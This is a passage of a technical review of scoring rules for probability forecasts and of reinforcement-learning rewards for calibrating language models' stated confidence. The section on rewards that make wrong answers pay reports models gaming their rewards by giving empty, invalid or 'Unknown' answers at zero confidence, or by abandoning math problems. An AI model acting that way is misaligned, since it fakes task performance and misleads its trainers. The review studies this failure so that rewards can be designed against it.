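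Clipping the whole forecast avoids this. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) raises any forecast below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers any above 0.999 to 0.999, then computes the log loss from the clipped value. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0 now has a loss of 0.001, the same as a forecast of 0.001. For an event with a true probability of 0.002, the best report is again 0.002. The clipped score is proper but not strictly proper, since every forecast from 0 to 0.001 gets the same score. An evaluator who cares about differences in that range has to set the limits closer to 0 and 1.

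### The number of events needed

Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.7. One forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 0.8. By Brier score, the second forecaster comes out ahead only if the event happens in more than 75% of cases, halfway between the two forecasts. By log loss, the crossing point is about 75.2%. The observed frequency has a standard error of √(0.21/n) after n events. The distance from 70% to the crossing point equals two standard errors when

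n = 4 × 0.21/0.05² = 336 for the Brier score,

n = 4 × 0.21/0.05226² ≈ 308 for the log loss.

With that many events, the correct forecaster has about a 98% chance of having the better score. But a researcher who requires an observed lead of two standard errors would see one only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 680 events with the Brier score or 620 with log loss. The two forecasters always have the same accuracy, because both predict yes every time.

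For two forecasts that differ by d, one of them correct, the same calculation gives 16p(1 − p)/d² events for the Brier score, so separating 0.7 from 0.72 would take 8,400. The log loss sometimes needs more events than the Brier score. If the true probability is 0.01 and the rival forecast is 0.02, the log loss needs about 2,010 events and the Brier score about 1,580. The probability at which two forecasts have equal expected log loss is always nearer the more extreme forecast, so the log loss needs fewer events than the Brier score to detect an overconfident rival and more to detect an underconfident one.

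These calculations assume that both forecasters face the same events. Pairing their scores by event removes the variation that comes from some events being harder to forecast for both. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked language models for probabilities on about 1,500 recent questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no further information. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (95% interval 0.173 to 0.193), and Opus 4.6 had 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). The two intervals overlap by more than half their widths. But in the paired comparison, the newer model was worse by an average of 0.009 per question, and the interval for this difference excluded zero. A difference of 0.004 between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 was not significant even with pairing.

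Repeated forecasts of the same event are not independent observations. In a training experiment, Ye and colleagues scored 3,188 forecasts of 230 events, with each event forecast four times on each of several dates. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole events, which accounts for the dependence between forecasts of the same event. Treating all the forecasts as independent would generally make the intervals too narrow.

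A difference in scores can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compares ways of combining forecasts on 4,974 questions, and sets 0.001 in advance as the smallest difference in Brier score of practical interest.

Lee and colleagues avoid most of the noise by forecasting simulated worlds. They pause a simulation, such as a city-building game, and run it forward 1,000 times with different random seeds. The share of runs in which an event happens estimates its true probability, with a standard error of at most 0.016. They can then score a forecast by its excess expected loss over that estimate, instead of by one random outcome. If the event happens in 700 of the 1,000 runs, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8 differ by 0.01 in excess Brier score on that question alone. This doesn't work for real events, because each has only one outcome.

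### Calibration and discrimination

An average score doesn't show why a forecaster did well or badly. For that, Dimitriadis and colleagues split it into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of the event. Discrimination is the improvement available from separating more likely cases from less likely ones. Miscalibration is the loss from assigning the wrong probabilities to those groups. For early stopping, Berta and colleagues split the log loss into calibration error and refinement error, which combines uncertainty and discrimination.

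Suppose a forecaster says 0.9 on half the days and 0.3 on the other half, and rain falls on 70% of the first group and 10% of the second. The overall frequency is 0.4. For the Brier score, the parts are as follows:

- Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- Discrimination is the average of (0.7 − 0.4)² and (0.1 − 0.4)², or 0.09.
- Miscalibration is the average of (0.9 − 0.7)² and (0.3 − 0.1)², or 0.04.

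The score is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.19. A second forecaster who says 0.4 every day is perfectly calibrated but has a worse score, 0.24. The first forecaster could improve to 0.15 by relabelling the forecasts as 0.7 and 0.1, but relabelling can't improve the second forecaster's score because those forecasts are already calibrated.

Expected calibration error would rank the second forecaster first, because a forecaster who always reports the overall frequency has a calibration error of zero. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, scored 23 language models and the prediction market on 1,367 events. The market's average Brier score, 0.187, was better than those of four of the five models they highlight, but its calibration error, 0.069, was worse than those of all five. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest calibration error of the five, 0.041, but the third-best Brier score, 0.194.

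A report should still include a separate figure for calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster who separates events from non-events well can have a good Brier score despite being overconfident. Anyone who weighs the forecast against costs needs the probability itself to be right. In the rain example, someone who acts when the forecast probability reaches 0.2 would act every day if they used the raw forecasts, although acting on only half the days would be better.

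Measuring miscalibration and discrimination on real data requires grouping forecasts, since few are exactly equal. Expected calibration error depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead use isotonic regression, which chooses the groups from the data and has no settings for the analyst to choose. They plot discrimination against miscalibration, with one point per forecaster, to show which poor scores recalibration could improve.

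### Reference forecasts

A Brier score of 0.12 would be good for coin flips and bad for an event that happens 10% of the time. Researchers therefore often report a skill score,

1 − (forecaster's score)/(reference score),

which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than the reference. When the event happens 10% of the time, always forecasting 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09 and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. A score of 0.12 then has a skill of −33% against the first reference and +52% against the second.

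A score is equitable if it gives all constant forecasts the same expected score, on the grounds that none of them shows any skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that no proper score is equitable, at least among scores that average a separate loss for each event. This is because, under a strictly proper score, the constant forecast equal to the event's long-run frequency must have a better expected score than every other constant. They recommend either requiring a forecaster to beat the best possible unskilled forecast, or dropping the word "skill" and comparing forecasters directly.

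They also warn that the Brier skill score isn't exactly proper when the reference is the frequency in the same sample. The denominator then depends on the outcomes, and samples with few events get more weight. If 100 events each have a 10% chance, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting about 9.1%. The distortion disappears as the sample grows, and using a frequency from earlier data avoids it.

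A Brier score that looks good on its own can still be worse than that of a strong reference forecast. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, the best language model alone had a Brier score of 0.095. The reference, an outside forecast recalibrated on past data, had 0.076, so the model's skill was −25%. Combining the two gave a score of 0.073, a skill of 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

### Forecasting benchmarks in 2026

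Most of the recent benchmarks covered here report at least one proper score, but they differ in almost everything else.

| Benchmark | Main measures | Also reported | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Brier score | Split into calibration and discrimination, paired differences | Frequency in the same set of questions |
| Ye and colleagues | Brier score, accuracy | Log score relative to the market | Equal probabilities, market |
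| Chi and colleagues | Accuracy | Brier and log scores, in an appendix | Same agents with live web access |
| Lee and colleagues | Excess Brier score, excess log loss | Correlation of forecasts with true probabilities | Frequencies in other simulated worlds |

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) reports accuracy, Brier score, log loss, calibration error and AUC-ROC, and examines the largest log losses separately. Its AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also reports the share of forecasts that its software couldn't read, which was at most 0.27%.

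The Brier scores aren't comparable across these benchmarks. The best is 0.546 in Ye and colleagues and 0.183 in Li and colleagues, but Ye and colleagues sum the squared errors over all options, and most of their events have more than two. Giving every option equal probability would score 0.771 on their events and 0.25 on the yes/no questions of Li and colleagues. Even on the same scale, scores depend on the mix of questions. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.102 on 34 geopolitics questions and 0.205 on 243 sports questions, a difference more than ten times as large as the one between the two Opus models. Yang and colleagues found that scores also improve as an event approaches its resolution, and they left out forecasts from the last three hours.

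Unusable answers can also distort a ranking. Ye and colleagues replace each one with equal probabilities for all options. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep notes between forecast dates improved its Brier score from 0.554 to 0.546, but its share of unusable answers also fell from 4.49% to 0.53%. On the forecasts that were usable both with and without notes, its score was 0.001 worse with notes. Replacement can even reward a model for failing to give a usable answer. Without research tools, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.896, worse than the 0.771 for equal probabilities, so an unusable answer scored better than its typical forecast. If unusable answers are dropped instead, a model can improve its average by failing on hard questions.

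Lee and colleagues score events with true probabilities between 5% and 95% by excess Brier score, and rarer events by excess log loss. Forecasting 1% for an event with a true probability of 4% gives the same excess Brier score as forecasting 50% for one with a true probability of 53%, but 14 times the excess log loss.

All 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events in the city-building game, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% when the true average was 1.5%. This doesn't by itself show that the models are miscalibrated, because Lee and colleagues selected these questions for their low true probabilities. A calibrated forecaster who couldn't tell rare events from common ones would also overestimate the rare ones. Testing calibration requires grouping questions by their forecast probability rather than their true probability.

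### A reporting list

An evaluation of probability forecasts should give the following:

- The exact formula of each score, including the version of the Brier score, the base of the logarithm and any floor or clipping.
- At least one strictly proper score, with accuracy only as an addition. If users' decision thresholds are known, the average cost at those thresholds belongs here too.
- The score of a simple reference forecast on the same events, and where the reference came from.
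- The number of separate events, and an interval for the paired difference between forecasters.
- Calibration and discrimination as separate figures, with the method of grouping.
- The share of missing or unusable forecasts, how the evaluator scored them, and the result on events that every forecaster answered.

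## Training language models on correct answers or on probability scores

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, and each stage can use a different one of the two fitting criteria compared so far. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text by minimising the log loss. If a passage continues with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give the lowest average log loss.

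The second stage often uses reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the standard score is a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards*).

### What a correctness reward maximises

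Suppose a model can't tell a large group of questions apart. Answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the other 30%. If the model gives answer A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This is one minus the expected sampled 0/1 loss, so it is the same straight line as for a single probability, and the best q is 1.

The simplest training method, REINFORCE, samples an answer and changes the model's parameters to raise the log probability of that answer, in proportion to the reward. If answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B the other 30%, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gives A probability q, then the average gradient with respect to the log odds of A is 0.4q(1 − q). Next-word training on text that contains the two answers in the same proportions gives 0.7 − q instead. At q = 0.7 the next-word gradient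 is zero, but the REINFORCE gradient is still 0.084. It falls to 0.004 at q = 0.99 but stays positive. A model trained with REINFORCE therefore approaches certainty ever more slowly, and a short training run may stop well before that.

Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. The loss of variety can also be a problem in itself. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 25,000 medical cases, most of which fit several diagnoses. When they sampled three answers per case from a model trained on correctness, only 62% were distinct. They then trained a model to list three different diagnoses in one response, with a point for each correct one. Their measure of how many correct diagnoses the three answers covered rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the first diagnosis was right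 only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer from the ordinary model.

The probability that a model gives an answer is different from the confidence it states in that answer, for example by writing "80%". Training with a correctness reward pushes that probability toward 0 or 1. The reward for a given answer is the same whatever confidence the model states, just as all forecasts above one half have the same thresholded 0/1 loss for a given outcome.

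### A reward with the gradient of the Brier score

A small change to the correctness reward makes the model's answer probabilities match the true ones. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe small models that choose from a list of options, such as the office that should handle a court document. They discuss a reward from an open reimplementation of a commercial model, which equals the correctness of the sampled option minus the model's own probability for it. Let p_a be the model's probability for option a, and let c_a be 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise. The average REINFORCE update is

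Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²,

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. The first step uses p_a ∇ln p_a = ∇p_a. The last expression is half the downhill gradient of the Brier score, summed over all options. Antunes and colleagues credit the observation to the author of the reimplementation.

In the example with answers A and B, suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9. The average reward is then 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 when the model samples A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 when it samples B, so training shifts probability towards B. The shift stops when A's probability reaches 0.7, because both averages are then zero.

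The identity holds only if the training program treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number, as REINFORCE does with any reward. A program that maximised the average reward, including its dependence on p_a, would end up at q = 0.6, where the average reward, 0.3 + 0.4q − q² − (1 − q)², is highest.

Antunes and colleagues don't use this reward, because they know the right option for every training case and can minimise the log loss and the Brier score directly. That leads to the same best probabilities without sampling noise. They consider reinforcement learning appropriate when only the result of the chosen action is known. For example, if a document is sent to the wrong office, nobody learns which office was right.

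The reward also requires the model's probability for each answer, which is easy to compute for a short list of options. For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and this sum is impractical to calculate. Researchers therefore ask such models to state a confidence, and they score that number.

### Scoring the stated confidence

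Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. For a stated confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

Both parts of their theorem follow from this formula. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p. That maximum is p², which increases with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. In the example, answer A with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, and answer B with a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09. Raising the confidence in answer A to 1 lowers its average reward to 0.40.

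They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict the next word. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence. For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone and asked for its confidence only after training. They also trained a separate classifier, by log loss, to predict whether that model's answers were right.

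The table gives results on new HotpotQA questions and averages over six other data sets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
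| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 0.9 points lower. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the model trained on both terms had a calibration error of 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model for an analysis reduced its error only to 0.34.

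Correctness training worsened calibration on the other data sets but not on HotpotQA, where the base model's calibration was even worse. The difference is probably due to accuracy, which rose by 23 points on HotpotQA and closed part of the gap with stated confidence. On the other data sets accuracy hardly changed, so the higher confidence made calibration worse. After training, the model's stated confidences were almost all above 0.9. Its calibration error was 0.37 at an accuracy of 63.0% and 0.46 at 53.9%, which is what a model would get by always stating a confidence of 1. On one of the other data sets, accuracy was about 90%, so this high confidence made the model look well calibrated.

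Correctness training worsened calibration less with other starting models. On the six other data sets, it left OLMo-2-7B's calibration error at 0.48 and raised Qwen3-8B's from 0.28 to 0.29. Adding the Brier term reduced these errors to 0.20 and 0.17. The evidence that scoring confidence improves calibration is therefore broader than the evidence that correctness training harms it.

The classifier shows that one can also train on correctness first and fit the probabilities afterwards. On HotpotQA, this worked almost as well as the combined reward, but it was less reliable on unfamiliar data and requires running a second large model.

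### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

A model that produces its own answer can make the outcome easy to predict by giving a bad answer. Under the Brier penalty alone, a nonsense answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained on correctness and trained it further on that penalty alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers.

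The correctness term has to outweigh this temptation, and with the log loss it doesn't. If the reward is correctness minus the log loss, an answer with a probability p of being right and a calibrated confidence earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. This is negative for every p below about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly zero. For an answer that is right half the time, the average is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193.

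Doubling the Brier penalty causes the same problem below p = 0.5. The table gives the expected reward for a calibrated answer under several reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns zero under all of them.

| Reward | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness − Brier | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
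| Correctness − log loss | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Brier alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a general test of whether a reward encourages accuracy. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If the confidence part is proper, the expected reward for a calibrated answer changes with its probability p of being right at the rate f(p) − g(p). Greater accuracy therefore raises the expected reward as long as a right answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, it is enough to check this condition as q approaches 0. The single Brier penalty just passes, because both rewards are 0 there. The double penalty fails, because a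 right answer gets −1 and a wrong one 0. The log loss also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls to minus infinity.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. When the reward included the log loss, the model did this almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.00. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log loss reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of gaming the reward.

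Tan and colleagues did find gaming on ordinary questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with several rewards on two sets of math problems and on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question. These are some of the accuracies.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
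| Correctness − Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness − 0.188 × log loss | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, the double Brier penalty reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the calculation, because hard questions are more often below the break-even point. On DeepMath, the model stopped trying to solve any problems, including easy ones that a correctness-trained model got right 53% of the time. The best policy under that reward would still have answered the problems it was likely to get right, so training went too far. On BigMath, the same reward did almost no damage. The break-even point shows when gaming increases the expected reward,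 but it doesn't predict whether a particular model will learn to do it.

The fifth row shows that the log loss is usable if its weight is small enough. At a weight of 0.188 (1/ln 202), giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%. Limiting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 removes the remaining incentive to give up.

### Penalising wrong guesses

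Under a correctness reward, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, in a paper published in *Nature* in 2026, argue that this encourages models to make things up. As Tan and colleagues describe their proposal, a right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a chosen confidence level. A guess with a probability p of being right then has an expected reward of

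p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3 and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer in the first case, for an expected 0.4 points. In the second it should decline, because answering would earn −0.2. If the instructions state t, the model can adjust how cautious it is.

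As with other decision thresholds, a fixed t only requires the model to determine whether its probability is above or below t. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining to answer, which creates the same incentives as t = 0.5. When they later required the resulting model to answer and state a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 from correctness training.

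Averaging over many values of t gives a reward for the confidence itself. A model that states a confidence of q counts as having answered every quiz with t below q and declined the rest. Tan and colleagues prove that the result passes their test for any non-negative weights on t. With weights of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

∫ 2(1 − t) dt from 0 to q = 1 − (1 − q)²,

and a wrong answer earns

−∫ 2t dt from 0 to q = −q².

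Damani and colleagues use these rewards. Their combination of correctness and Brier score is therefore a weighted average of the scores on Kalai and colleagues' quizzes, with less weight on the quizzes that require more confidence.

### Low-confidence answers in open-ended forecasting

Even when a scoring rule doesn't reward gaming, its reward for attempting an answer can be too small to affect training. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model gave one answer to each question and its confidence in that answer. They compared three rewards on 207 validation questions: correctness alone, a "Brier score", and the sum of the two. Their "Brier score" already includes a correctness term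 and is identical to the combined reward of Damani and colleagues.

Training on correctness alone gave such poor calibration that the average Brier score, on a scale where higher is better, was below zero. The model would have scored higher by giving the same answers with a confidence of 0. The combined reward improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 in about 40% of samples. Adding a second correctness term reduced this to about 4%, with higher accuracy and an equally good Brier score.

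The theorem only identifies the best policy, so this doesn't contradict it. For an answer with a 5% chance of being right, the combined reward averages 0.05² = 0.0025, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". With the extra correctness term, it averages 0.0525, 21 times as much. The larger reward encourages the model to keep trying on hard questions, where it might discover better answers. The extra term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the best confidence to state is still the true probability.

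A similar effect may explain another result of Tan and colleagues. One of their rewards is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It passes their test, but for unlikely answers it gives only about half as much reward as correctness minus Brier. Accuracy on the hard DeepMath problems was 29.2% with this reward and 39.8% with correctness minus Brier.

### Drift to extreme forecasts

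When a model forecasts a yes/no event, its probability is its answer. It can't choose an easier event, so the Brier score works without a correctness term. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. Even so, one version put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. In one response, the model gave a probability of 1 but included the caveat "unless I'm missing something".

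Some extreme forecasts are justified, since some events are nearly certain. But the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9% when Turtel and colleagues removed one step from their training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The standard version then divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this division is the step they removed.

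A group of two responses shows the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model samples forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8. If the event happens, their Brier rewards are −0.16 and −0.04, so the 0.8 forecast is 0.06 above the group average. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.64, and the 0.8 forecast is 0.14 below average. Its expected advantage is 0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0, as it should be for two forecasts equally far from the truth. The standard deviations are 0.06 and 0.14, so dividing by them turns the advantages into +1 and −1. The expected advantage of the 0.8 forecast is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

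After the division, the advantages in a group of two depend only on which forecast was closer to the outcome. The higher forecast always has an expected advantage of 2p − 1, so training pushes the forecasts towards 1 whenever p is above one half. The sampled 0/1 loss has the same effect, even though the reward is strictly proper. Replacing the Brier score with the log loss would make no difference.

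Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, analyse large groups and events with any number of outcomes. They prove that training with the division aims at a distorted set of probabilities. Each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation that the sampled forecasts' rewards would have if that outcome occurred, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. (A small constant added to the standard deviation is left out here.) If half the forecasts are 0.6 and half are 0.8, the target for the event in the example is

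(0.7/0.06) / (0.7/0.06 + 0.3/0.14) ≈ 0.84.

Once the forecasts have risen to 0.8 and 0.9, the target is 0.93. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between outcomes.

To test this, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on events from the Forecast-Dojo benchmark, which Ye had also led. They used a Brier reward and a log reward, each with and without the division. With the division, the Brier and log scores both worsened steadily during training, whichever was the reward. Accuracy stayed about the same, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem. Nearly all of the worsening came from miscalibration, with forecasts that were too extreme.

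Their log reward had the same floor as the Forecast-Dojo evaluation, so it wasn't proper. They used the Brier reward for their main model.

That model, trained without the division, could search for news before each forecast. On 230 later events, training raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% and improved its Brier score, summed over all outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626. To find out why, Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models identical sets of articles. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. When the forecasting model was kept the same, replacing the articles found by the original model with those found by the trained model improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from estimating better probabilities from the evidence.

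Without the division, Turtel and colleagues' model also sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. They added penalties for this and trained on a further 100,000 generated questions, after which 13.1% of forecasts were in the two extreme ranges. They showed the model each question only once, because a second pass led it to memorise the outcomes. Their best version used a different algorithm, which also avoids the division, and combined seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 new questions its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.
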